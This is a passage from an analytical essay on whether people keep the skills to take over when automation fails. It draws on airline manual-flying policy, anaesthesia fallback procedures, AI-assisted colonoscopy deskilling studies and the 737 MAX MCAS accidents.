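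Extended envelope training is the closest match to what went wrong on Air France 447. Casner and colleagues tested their pilots before it was compulsory, so pilots today may well do better with false speed readings. But two years is a long gap between sessions when mental skills can fade within four months. Making one unfamiliar failure familiar is worth doing, though it doesn't show that pilots could handle a different unexpected failure. Repeating Casner's experiment now would test whether the training works for speed failures and whether it carries over to altimeter and heading failures, which the rule doesn't name.

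None of these requirements sets a minimum amount of hand-flying on ordinary flights. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation*, a January 2016 audit by the US Transportation Department's Inspector General, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. The FAA also had no adequate process for assessing pilots' manual flying or how well they monitored the automation, and it had not made sure that airlines trained them enough in these skills. The Inspector General recommended standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to develop, maintain and demonstrate these skills.

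### How much to fly by hand on ordinary flights

The FAA has since encouraged more manual flying with passengers on board. In a 2017 safety alert, it supported policies that let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and potentially an entire flight where practical and permitted. Werfelman reported that it also advised airlines not to set quotas for manual flying hours without scientific evidence. In November 2022, the FAA published an advisory circular on managing the flight path, AC 120-123. According to Niles in *Europe Urges Automation, FAA Stresses Stick And Rudder*, the FAA uses the circular to stress manual skills and continued practice so that pilots can take over if the automation fails.

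The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, its June 2025 bulletin, recommends the FAA circular as guidance but notes that it allows for "extensive manual flight during normal operations". EASA wants airlines to first carefully assess the weather, the traffic, the crew's workload and experience, and the altitude, and then write into their manuals when pilots may fly by hand.

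The bulletin is not binding, and EASA decided that the problem did not justify a mandatory safety directive. The FAA circular is also only advice, so airlines in Europe and the US can mostly keep their existing practices. According to EASA, some European airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height.

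The FAA and EASA disagree more about how to weigh two risks than about whether skills fade. Manual flying on an ordinary flight exposes passengers to some extra chance of error, but it improves the pilot's chance of rescuing a later flight. The studies by Ebbatson and by Haslbeck and Hoermann support the FAA's belief that regular practice helps. They don't show how many errors pilots would make while practising, which is what worries EASA. Nobody seems to have good figures for both risks.

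Ordinary flights also give pilots little chance to practise flying by hand at cruising altitude, and neither regulator can easily change that. At the altitudes where most airliners cruise, air traffic controllers separate aircraft vertically by only 1,000 feet, and crews rely on the autopilot to hold their altitude precisely. EASA therefore lists altitude among the things to consider before flying by hand, and suggests levels outside this band. Pilots can practise approaches by hand with passengers on board, but they have to practise for an emergency like Air France 447 in a simulator.

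Many pilots get less practice than either regulator would like. In a 2019 survey by the International Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*.

A more recent survey asked the airlines themselves. Sunjoo Advani, president of the consultancy International Development of Technology, presented it at a European training conference in late 2025, in a talk prepared with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) gives the number of airlines as 22 in one place and 23 in another. The larger number is more likely to be right, because two reported results, 30% and 17%, match seven and four airlines out of 23 but no whole number out of 22.

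About 30% of the airlines said they had limited knowledge of how well their pilots could fly by hand. Only 17% restricted manual flying training to simulators, and all the European respondents said they used both simulators and ordinary flights. Most respondents favoured practice on ordinary flights but disagreed about making any of it compulsory. The respondents were training managers and chief pilots, who have a reason to describe their own programmes favourably, and Advani was sceptical of some of their answers. The survey is also far too small to represent the world's airlines.

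Airlines routinely analyse recorded flight data to find unsafe flying, such as descending too steeply or flying too fast. The survey's most useful finding may be one respondent's comment that pilots are afraid of straying outside the limits and showing up in this data, because "They don't want to show up as being the bad guys." Another respondent said that less experienced pilots fly by hand less than experienced ones, so those who most need the practice may be getting the least. These are managers' impressions, and the survey doesn't measure how common the fear is.

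EASA wants airlines to use flight-data monitoring to see whether manual flying leads to more or larger deviations, and to adjust their policies accordingly. That is a sensible way to get the missing figures on risk. But if many pilots respond to the monitoring by leaving the autopilot on, the data will look reassuring because only the confident ones will still be flying by hand. An airline could reduce this problem by letting pilots declare a practice approach in advance, and by reporting small deviations on those approaches to the training department without the pilot's name.

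## Does practice preserve the skill? Evidence from anaesthesia and other medicine

Airline pilots can practise some manual flying on ordinary trips. Anaesthetists can practise some fallback skills, but not others, in their routine work, which makes them a useful comparison. For major surgery, they give drugs that keep the patient unconscious and often paralyse the muscles, including those used for breathing. A ventilator then pushes gas into the lungs through a tube, and in some hospitals a computer adjusts the drug doses.

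If the ventilator fails, the anaesthetist can squeeze a bag by hand to ventilate the patient, which anaesthetists do routinely. If no tube or mask will get oxygen into the patient, someone has to cut an airway through the front of the neck, which many anaesthetists never do. If the computer that sets the drug doses fails, the anaesthetist goes back to setting them. How often anaesthetists do this depends on how good the computer is.

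### Squeezing a bag when the ventilator fails

A self-inflating bag is about the size of a rugby ball. The anaesthetist disconnects the patient's breathing tube from the machine, attaches the bag and squeezes it every few seconds. After each squeeze the bag springs back and refills with room air, or with oxygen if a cylinder is attached. It needs no electricity or gas supply, so whatever stopped the ventilator is unlikely to stop the bag. The bag doesn't deliver anaesthetic vapour, though, so a patient who was being kept asleep by vapour will need an injected drug instead.

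Anaesthetists get plenty of practice at ventilating patients by hand, because they often do it for a minute or two at the start of an operation, before the tube is in. The main risk is that the bag is missing or broken, and the professional rules concentrate on that. *Checking Anaesthetic Equipment 2012*, from the Association of Anaesthetists of Great Britain and Ireland, states that the bag "must be immediately available in any location where anaesthesia may be given". It also calls for equipment checks at the start of every operating session and shorter checks before each patient. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' 2008 recommendations for a daily check begin with verifying that the bag and a spare oxygen cylinder are "available and functioning". *Checking anaesthesia delivery systems* (2014), from the Australian and New Zealand College of Anaesthetists, calls for confirmation that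 "a secondary means of oxygenation and positive pressure ventilation" is at hand.

None of these documents is a law. The British one is a consensus guideline and is under review, according to the Association of Anaesthetists' *Checking anaesthetic equipment* web page. But other bodies can give guidelines force. In 2012, according to AAGBI, the scheme that covers English hospitals for negligence claims required them to train staff to use and check the equipment.

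The British checks also cover whether the anaesthetist will notice a failure. Once a week, someone has to disconnect the oxygen hose and confirm that the alarm sounds for at least seven seconds. Many modern machines test themselves when switched on. The anaesthetist doesn't have to repeat those tests but must know which ones the machine has done. A machine can't test a separate bag hanging beside it, so a person still has to check the bag.

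AAGBI describes failure to check the equipment as a major factor in many accidents, some of which ended in brain damage or death, but gives no figures for how often the bag saves a patient. The case for the bag therefore rests more on how it works than on measured outcomes. It is still strong because the person is already in the room, uses the skill routinely and has a device that doesn't share the ventilator's faults.

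### Cutting an airway through the neck

Anaesthetists call the worst airway emergency "can't intubate, can't oxygenate". *Difficult Airway Society 2025 guidelines for management of unanticipated difficult tracheal intubation* (2025), from a British specialist society, gives four plans in order. Plan A is to intubate, or pass a tube through the mouth or nose into the windpipe. Plan B is a supraglottic airway, a device that sits in the throat above the vocal cords, and Plan C is an ordinary facemask. If all of these fail, Plan D is an emergency front-of-neck airway. Without it, the patient will suffer brain damage within minutes.

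The cut goes through the cricothyroid membrane, a small soft gap between two cartilages just below the Adam's apple. The Difficult Airway Society's *eFONA Action card* (2025) tells the anaesthetist to get help, declare the emergency, make sure the patient's muscles are fully relaxed, keep giving oxygen and extend the neck as far as possible. An anaesthetist who has already located the membrane by touch or with ultrasound can stab straight through it. If the membrane cannot be felt, or nobody has checked, the default is to cut the skin vertically first. In the usual British technique, the anaesthetist then slides a thin flexible guide (a bougie) into the windpipe and passes a breathing tube over it.

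Hardly anyone gets to practise this on patients. *When Our "Best" Isn't Good Enough*, a case report, cites estimates that between about 1 in 53,000 and 1 in 2,500 airways end in this emergency. An anaesthetist who manages 500 airways a year for 30 years would expect to meet it between 0.3 and 6 times, and a colleague or surgeon may then do the cutting. *Impact of simulation-based training on bougie-assisted cricothyrotomy technique* reports that more than 94% of anaesthetists in China had no experience of the procedure and at most about a quarter had received relevant training.

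NAP4, a national audit that the Royal College of Anaesthetists and the Difficult Airway Society published in 2011, is the best-known evidence on how these attempts turn out. For a year, it asked UK hospitals to report serious airway complications, including every emergency front-of-neck airway. Doctors who tried to push a narrow tube, or cannula, through the membrane failed about 60% of the time, while surgical cuts nearly always worked. But surgeons made many of those cuts, so the comparison partly reflects who was operating. The audit may also have missed some cases, perhaps more often when things went well, because it depended on hospitals to report them.

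British guidance has since favoured the scalpel, as *Emergency front of neck access in airway management* (Price and McCoy, 2019) explains. But an anaesthetist who has never used a scalpel on a neck won't necessarily match a surgeon's success rate, so training matters a great deal.

British rules on training are less specific than those on equipment checks. The 2025 guideline includes education and training among its 65 recommendations, but it is an expert consensus and not legally binding. Madden and Dua's *DAS 2025 Education Package* describes the accompanying teaching material, which includes short workplace sessions, table-top exercises and full simulations. This material was downloaded more than 31,000 times in its first two months. Its main aim is "regular rehearsal", but it sets no interval, and hospitals can choose which parts to use. A British anaesthetist may therefore have a required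 schedule for checking a bag but no comparable one for practising with a scalpel.

The Australian and New Zealand College comes closer to a binding requirement. Its professional development programme, which members use to show that they have kept up their skills, makes emergency-response training compulsory. Under the version introduced in 2014, members had to complete two activities in every three-year cycle, chosen from a list that included this airway emergency, cardiac arrest, severe allergic reactions and major bleeding. A member could therefore meet the requirement without ever practising cutting an airway.

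### How long one training session lasts

In 2011 Boet and colleagues published *Complex procedural skills are retained for a minimum of 1 yr after a single high-fidelity simulation training session*, a study of 38 anaesthetists. The anaesthetists faced the emergency in a simulator, received training in a front-of-neck procedure and repeated the scenario straight afterwards. They were retested after either six months or a year, and both groups kept most of the improvement in speed and technique.

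Bielka, Kuchyn and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at whether people would start the procedure in *Difficult airway simulation-based training for anaesthesiologists*. They tested 24 anaesthetists in Kyiv before training, the next day and six months later. None had performed the procedure on a patient, although eight said they had been in an emergency where they could neither intubate nor ventilate.

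| In the simulated emergency | Before training | Next day | Six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never started a front-of-neck airway | 19 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 6 of 19 |
| Made more than three attempts to intubate | 14 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 6 of 19 |
| Did not call for help | 11 of 24 | 2 of 24 | 2 of 19 |
| Average time before starting the airway | 456 seconds | 258 seconds | 250 seconds |

Before the training, three of the 24 participants got air into the manikin's lungs through the neck. The next day 18 did, so the rescue probability in this drill rose from about 13% to 75%. Most of the gain came from more people deciding to operate. Five began the procedure before training, and 20 did the day after. A proficient person can do the operation in about 40 seconds. Deciding that the other plans have failed takes much longer, and some of that time is unavoidable because the anaesthetist has to try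 them first.

It is less clear how much of the improvement lasted. The proportion who never started the airway rose from 17% to 32% at six months, but with so few people this could easily be chance. Five of the 24 did not return for that test. The proportion would have been 25% if all five had returned and started the airway, and 46% if all five had returned and none had started. The paper also appears to report 16 successful operations at six months, which doesn't fit with its finding that only 13 people started one. Even so, the six-month results are much better than those before training.

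In an earlier study that Bielka and colleagues cite, by contrast, training made anaesthetists quicker to start the procedure and restore ventilation but had no detectable effect on how well they followed the guideline. An experienced doctor may learn to use the scalpel but keep an old habit of trying the tube again. The airline studies also suggested that hand skills and mental skills need separate tests.

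Other studies show everything from slight decay after a year to clear decay within three months:

- *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 69 trainee emergency doctors who practised cutting an airway on a 3D-printed model. They stopped improving after about six attempts, twice as many as the US training body recommends. A year later, their first attempt was slightly worse than their previous best, but they needed fewer repetitions to beat it.
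- *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills* tested emergency doctors who normally treat adults on procedures that children rarely need. Performance was 15% lower half a year after training and then held steady. By four years, it was no better than that of doctors who had never had the training.
- *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which 38 people with no surgical experience learned two basic tasks over two weeks. Those who stopped practising were worse after three months and worse again after six, while those who continued kept their skill.

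These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Boet's participants were qualified anaesthetists who already knew the anatomy and had to learn one short procedure. The surgical beginners also had to learn to handle the instruments, and they had no related daily work to help them maintain what they learned. The children's emergencies involved several steps, and doctors left out more of them as time passed, which can happen long before someone forgets how to do each step.

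Tests of retention should count the first attempt, without a warm-up. A doctor who needs two attempts to get back to an old standard has retained a lot and needs little retraining, but the patient only benefits from the first attempt. The study with the 3D-printed model did at least report the first attempt separately.

Repeated testing can also preserve the skill. Participants who face the same scenario on the same type of manikin two or three times get more practice than someone who takes a single course, and they know what to expect. Boet's result thus shows that people can retain the skill for a year under good conditions, but not that yearly training is enough. The faster decay in other studies and the low cost of a short refresher favour more frequent practice, perhaps a few cuts on a model every three to six months. A hospital could check this by randomly assigning some of its anaesthetists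 to yearly sessions and others to quarterly ones, then giving everyone an unannounced test.

### From the manikin to the patient

A manikin's neck has normal anatomy unless someone modifies it. *Adult front of neck airway*, a review, reports that almost three-quarters of the emergency front-of-neck cases in NAP4 involved patients with disease of the head, neck or face, and it cites a study in which the figure was 85%. Tumours, swelling or earlier surgery can hide the landmarks the anaesthetist learned to feel for. Someone who always succeeds on a standard manikin may still be poorly prepared for the patients most likely to need the procedure.

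The decision to operate is also easier in a simulator. Participants in a course on difficult airways expect a difficult airway, and nobody dies if they cut too early. A real anaesthetist has to accept that a routine case has become an emergency, then cut into the neck of someone who might have been saved by one more attempt with the tube. Bielka and colleagues mention distortions that work in the opposite direction, such as delays in the simulation and participants who may not trust the help on offer. Simulator results are probably too optimistic about the decision to operate, though they may not be too optimistic in every respect.

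Researchers have tried to link training to patient outcomes for intubation, a more common skill. *Reality matters* followed a helicopter emergency service whose staff trained on preserved human bodies, and found that the training carried over to good results in the field. But the service made other changes at the same time, including new protocols and rapid feedback, so the study can't show how much training on the bodies contributed. A similar study of front-of-neck airways would take far longer because a single service performs so few.

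A national register is the realistic alternative. The Difficult Airway Society's *Had a Plan D?* announced one that has been collecting British cases since 30 March 2026. Hospitals must approve their participation before they can enter a case, so coverage may be uneven. The register would be especially useful if it recorded when each operator had last practised, how long they took to decide and whether the patient's neck was abnormal. Researchers could then compare operators who had practised recently with those who hadn't, though keener operators may practise more, which might explain some of any difference.

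Front-of-neck access is an override that can rescue a patient, but how often it would do so is still uncertain. Hospitals have good reason to keep it, since a patient who has reached Plan D has no better option, but they also have good reason not to rely on it. The 2025 guideline takes this approach, putting more emphasis on succeeding at the first intubation than on managing failure.

### When a computer sets the doses

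In closed-loop anaesthesia, sensors measure how the patient is responding, and a computer adjusts the drugs to keep the measurements near a target. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues (2023) tested a system that controls propofol, which keeps the patient asleep, remifentanil, which blocks pain, and rocuronium, which relaxes the muscles. The computer aims to keep a score derived from the brain's electrical activity between 35 and 55, and it checks how the muscles respond to small electric pulses. It has no direct measure of pain, so it works out the remifentanil dose from how that drug changes the amount of propofol the patient needs.

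The researchers randomly assigned 120 patients at five Japanese hospitals to the computer or to an anaesthetist adjusting the drugs by hand. All three effects were in range for 87% of the operation with the computer and 65% with the anaesthetist. There were no serious adverse events in the safety evaluation.

The 22-point gap makes the anaesthetists look worse than they were. Pain control was almost perfect in both groups. Muscle relaxation counted as adequate only when the patient's muscles responded to exactly one of four pulses, and Nagata and colleagues accept that many operations don't need such steady relaxation. The computer worked continuously towards the same targets that the researchers used to judge it, while a person may reasonably let a reading drift if the patient is doing well. The trial shows that a machine can hold a set of numbers steadier than people do, but it doesn't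 show that people were giving bad anaesthetics for a third of the time.

*Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) describes another trial with similar results, run at several centres. A two-drug controller kept brain activity and heart rate closer to target than manual dosing did. The quality of manual control varied between centres, while the automatic results were nearly the same everywhere. No fully automatic system was approved for commercial use in the US at the time, but Seger and Cannesson expected automation to be the norm in operating rooms within 10 years.

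An anaesthetist watched every patient in the Japanese trial and could step in. The researchers say this supervision is still necessary because a monitor or drug line can fail, and the anaesthetist must then respond quickly. They did not test how well anaesthetists would do so. A fair test would be to switch the controller off without warning partway through a simulated operation, then compare anaesthetists who normally use it with others who dose by hand.

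Such a takeover is harder than picking up a bag, which works the same way whatever happened in the previous hour. The right dose of propofol depends on how much is already in the body and how this patient has reacted so far. An anaesthetist who set the earlier doses knows this, but one who was watching the screen has to reconstruct it. Bainbridge's plant operators had the same problem. If the takeover begins because a sensor is giving false readings, the anaesthetist also lacks some of the information needed to dose by hand.

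Designers can make the first few minutes safer. To keep the patient from waking up, the Japanese system gradually raised its propofol target when the brain signal became unreliable, and it never let the target fall below a set minimum. In one patient the minimum proved too high, and the brain score often stayed below the intended range. The designers deliberately accepted some excess sedation in exchange for this protection, which gives the anaesthetist time to find the fault.

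In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance for makers of closed-loop medical devices. It covers "fallback modes", the states a device enters when it can no longer control the patient as intended. It also raises the possibility that clinicians will lose skill or stop paying close attention when a device does the work. The guidance does not bind manufacturers or require hospitals to give their staff practice, so even a well-designed handover can pass control to a clinician who is no longer ready to take it.

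### Why better controllers make the fallback harder

A controller that often needs manual correction keeps its supervisor in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia* (Giri, Firdhos and Vida, 2025) cites a comparison in which people had to intervene 8 times per case with an automated system and 22 times without one. In heart surgery, another system ran the whole anaesthetic without manual intervention in 80% of cases. An anaesthetist who used such a system for 500 operations a year would still have to intervene in about 100 of them. If the system could run 99% of cases without intervention, that number would fall to five.

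Those five would also be difficult, because the computer would have dealt with the steady, predictable patients and left the anaesthetist with faulty sensors, sudden bleeding and unusual reactions to drugs. Automation would therefore take away the simple cases that beginners normally learn on first.

Anaesthetists can practise manual dosing on real patients at little risk, whereas nobody can justify cutting a healthy patient's neck to practise a front-of-neck airway. They could leave the controller off in, say, one suitable operation in ten. Patients under manual control in the Japanese trial had no serious adverse events, which is some reassurance, though 60 patients are too few to rule out a rare harm. A department could also track how closely anaesthetists hold the targets in these operations and whether their control gets worse over the years.

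Reluctance to switch off the controller may be the bigger obstacle. If the controller appears to perform better on every measure, anaesthetists and hospital managers will find it hard to explain to a patient why it was off.

### Sedasys and the skill of a second person

The Sedasys machine, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave propofol for mild to moderate sedation during routine examinations of the gut, so that an anaesthetist did not have to stay in the room. The FDA approved it in 2013 for healthy or mildly ill adults only. One condition was that an anaesthesia professional be immediately available as a fallback, to assist or advise the team.

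This condition relied on an anaesthetist outside the room to rescue a patient who stopped breathing. The anaesthetist used that skill every day, whereas the doctor and nurse operating the machine might never have learned it, and refresher training cannot restore a skill that someone never had. But the rescue then depended on the team noticing the problem, calling soon enough and getting a response before the lack of oxygen did damage. How strict "immediately available" is depends on where the anaesthetist is and whether another patient needs them.

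In a randomised trial that Giri and colleagues cite, patients on Sedasys spent less time at low oxygen levels and had fewer adverse events (5.8% against 8.7%) than patients who received standard sedation without propofol. But the machine could not manage a blocked airway, and the trial compared it with another sedation method rather than with an anaesthetist at the bedside. The company withdrew it in 2016 after poor sales, which Giri and colleagues attribute to cost, resistance from anaesthetists, worries about safety and liability, and the lack of payment from insurers. The staffing condition may have contributed, because a clinic that must keep an anaesthetist nearby saves less by buying a machine to replace one. The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about whether the arrangement was safe.

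### Colonoscopists after AI arrived

The most discussed evidence of skill loss from medical AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software analyses the same video and marks suspicious spots on the screen. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of a doctor's patients in whom the doctor finds adenomas, because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

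Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before AI software was introduced and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors they had measured.

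The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors working without AI over the same months. The patients in the later period may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, or detection may have been falling anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?* also mentions seasonal variation, and three months on either side is too short a period to rule it out. The review found no other study that directly measured unaided performance after exposure to AI.

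In a larger, later study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. "Inexperienced" doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies when the study began, and the others had done more. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that correlates with the adenoma detection rate and doesn't require a laboratory test.

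| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Once it was off, neither group's performance differed detectably from its starting level. The inexperienced group looks better in the last column than in the first, but the difference disappears after adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination.

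The Norwegian trial weakens the case for rapid skill loss but doesn't settle it. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a six-point fall like the Polish one but includes a fall of about five points. One experienced doctor's rate dropped from 36.1% to 28.5%, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, though the second doctor did only 47 examinations in the final phase. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed, so the group's result mostly reflects the other four.

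Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors did their later unaided examinations while AI was in routine use at their centres, so they may have got used to its help and looked less carefully without it. In Norway the software was removed completely, and any such habit had months to fade. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. If this explanation is correct, the Polish doctors still had the skill but had stopped applying it fully. This is more likely than forgetting it within three months, because they were still doing unaided colonoscopies. A growth missed while the software is down harms the patient just as much either way, but a changed habit should be easier to reverse than a lost ability.

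*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) proposes regular "AI-off" assessments for trainee surgeons. The trainee reaches a diagnosis and a plan alone, then sees the AI's suggestion and explains any disagreement. The paper is an editorial and reports no trial of the method, but the assessments would both give trainees practice and measure their unaided skill.

The Norwegian figures allow a rough estimate of how AI-off days would affect polyp detection in colonoscopy. If inexperienced doctors switched the software off for one examination in ten, they would find polyps of this size in about 0.8 fewer patients per 100 examinations. The trial detected no such reduction for experienced doctors. Unaided practice would therefore lead to the fewest missed polyps among doctors who already have the skill. Trainees, who still have to build it, would miss more unless a supervisor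 or the software checked the video after they had looked for themselves.

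## Is there time to act, and does the control work? Evidence from aircraft and cars

A person who has kept the skill can still fail, because the control may do nothing or it may be too late to use it. Accident records are a good source on both problems because flight recorders and car computers log what the machine did and what the person tried, often to a fraction of a second.

### The 737 MAX and its trim controls

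Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how the aircraft handled when its wings met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. MCAS also made the MAX feel enough like the older model that pilots could switch to it without simulator training. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes how MCAS worked.

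MCAS operated only with the flaps up and the autopilot off. If a sensor on the nose indicated a steep angle, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time, so a single false reading could make it push the nose down in normal flight. At low speed, one activation could move the stabiliser 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds.

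Pilots had three ways to respond. They could pull back on the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged flaps behind the stabiliser. They could press thumb switches that drove the stabiliser's electric motor the other way, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Or they could turn off the motor with either of two cutout switches, then move the stabiliser by turning a large wheel beside the seat.

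On the previous generation of 737, one cutout switch disconnected the automatic commands and the other disconnected the thumb switches, so pilots could stop the automation and still use the motor. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, so pilots who stopped the automation also lost the use of the motor. On other 737s, pulling back on the column stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. MCAS had to be able to move it nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled that protection while MCAS was active.

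### The three-second assumption

When Boeing assessed the risk of an unwanted activation, it followed FAA guidance and assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. In that time the stabiliser moves 0.81 degrees, about a third of a full activation. Boeing expected pilots to hold the nose up with the column, use the thumb switches until the force was gone, and treat any continuing movement as a runaway stabiliser, a fault for which they had memorised a procedure.

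Boeing therefore rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating did not require the detailed failure analysis that, according to KNKT, could have identified the danger of relying on one sensor. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly instead of giving MCAS a false sensor reading, so the test pilots didn't face the other effects of a bad sensor, such as conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Boeing's staff discussed repeated activations but judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed pilots would fully reverse each one.

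The assessment relied on a human action that nobody had demonstrated in the conditions a failed sensor would create, and the action was first tested in those conditions with passengers on board.

### Two crews with the same controls

On 28 October 2018, Lion Air flight 043 left Denpasar for Jakarta with a faulty angle sensor. The stick shaker started at takeoff and continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain saw that his instruments were wrong and handed control to the first officer, whose instruments were right. When MCAS began pushing the nose down, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit told the captain that the aircraft was diving. The first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

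After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches. A few minutes later he turned the power back on, and the movements resumed almost at once, so he cut the power again. The crew used the hand wheel for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta.

Flight data showed that the pilots responded to the first activation within two or three seconds by pulling on the column, about as quickly as Boeing had assumed. But they needed 3 minutes and 40 seconds to understand what was wrong, far longer than Boeing had assumed.

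The captain's written report didn't mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. They never recognised the fault as a runaway stabiliser, and all 189 people on board died.

On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, another 737 MAX, just after take-off from Addis Ababa. Boeing and regulators had told airlines about MCAS after the Lion Air crash, so this crew knew more. They moved the cutout switches about 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, much sooner than the Lion Air 043 crew. When MCAS commanded another nose-down movement five seconds later, the stabiliser didn't move, so the switches had worked.

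But the stabiliser was still set for a steep descent. BEA's web page on the crash, *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, explains why. The first activation moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units, where lower numbers mean more nose-down. The captain pressed the thumb switches for only two seconds, which barely moved the stabiliser. He then pressed them for nine seconds, which reversed the second activation but not the first. The crew cut the power with the stabiliser at 2.3 units.

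Holding the nose up then took an average pull of about 94 pounds (43 kg) for two and a half minutes. US design rules allow a two-handed pull of at most 75 pounds for a short time in certification tests, and 10 pounds for a long time. A little over a minute after the cutout, the first officer tried the hand wheel and said it wasn't working.

The air loads made the wheel too hard to turn. The captain had selected a speed of 238 knots, but the engines were still at take-off power and the aircraft was flying at more than 360 knots. Air loads rise with the square of speed, so they were more than twice what they would have been at 238 knots. Pulling on the column made the wheel even harder to turn, because the raised elevators pressed against the stabiliser.

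The captain finally said "Put them up", and the crew restored the power. The Ethiopian inquiry, quoted by FlightGlobal, said the crew were most likely looking for another way to relieve the force. They made two brief nose-up inputs with the thumb switches. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into a field, killing all 157 people on board.

| | Lion Air 043 | Ethiopian 302 |
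|---|---|---|
| Pilot flying | First officer, with correct instruments | Captain, with false readings |
| Other pilots in the cockpit | Two | One, with about 300 hours' experience |
| Checklist for unreliable airspeed | Done | Not done |
| Time to identify the runaway stabiliser | 3 min 40 s | About 38 s |
| Stabiliser before cutout | Repeatedly moved back | Most of the first activation still in place |
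| Hand wheel | Worked | Did not work |

The airspeed checklist probably mattered a great deal, because its steps include disconnecting the automatic throttle and setting a lower, fixed power. On the Lion Air flight, this would have limited the speed, keeping the wheel easier to turn. The Ethiopian crew left the throttle engaged, and the BEA found no sign that they had noticed the warning about conflicting airspeed readings.

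The investigators disagree about how much of this was the crew's fault. The Ethiopian report gives MCAS activation as the only probable cause. The BEA accepts that MCAS contributed but also blames the crew's excessive speed, too little use of the thumb switches and poor coordination. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought a crew that managed the event properly could have recovered.

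The NTSB may be right that recovery was possible, since the Lion Air 043 crew managed it. But the wheel worked only if pilots had first controlled the speed and moved the stabiliser most of the way back, while the stick shaker was going and half of the instruments were wrong. Boeing's bulletin after the Lion Air crash mentioned using the thumb switches before the cutout only as an option, in a note, and didn't warn that the wheel might otherwise be impossible to turn. According to Aviation Week, regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but didn't require formal pilot training. Ethiopian Airlines sent the information out electronically, so, according to the BEA, it couldn't know whether pilots had understood it.

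Three crews are known to have faced this failure in passenger service, and one landed. Three flights are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, but they are evidence against a very high one. If crews coped 99% of the time, the chance of two or more failures in three attempts would be about 3 in 10,000. If they coped 90% of the time, the chance would still be only about 3%. One or two unreported successes would make these figures less extreme, but the record would still give little support to the assumption that pilots would nearly always cope.

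### What regulators changed

The two crashes led to a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In November 2020 the FAA let the MAX fly again in the US, on conditions that mostly reduced the need for pilots to rescue the plane. MCAS now compares both angle sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can activate only once for each steep-angle event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract with the column alone.

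Boeing also had to fix the warning that appears when the two sensors disagree. It had intended the warning to work on every MAX, but a software mistake made it work only on aircraft with an optional display that about 20% of airlines had bought. Neither Lion Air nor Ethiopian had bought the display.

The FAA also required simulator training, including practice with a runaway stabiliser and the hand wheel. The new checklist tells pilots to relieve the force with the thumb switches before cutting the power. It also explains that slowing down makes the wheel easier to turn and that both pilots can turn it together. European regulators, who approved the aircraft's return in January 2021, let crews silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker.

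### When pilot and autopilot push in opposite directions

A conflict over control of the stabiliser had destroyed an airliner 25 years earlier. On 26 April 1994, the first officer of China Airlines flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which is used to abandon a landing and climb. The crew then engaged the autopilot without leaving that mode.

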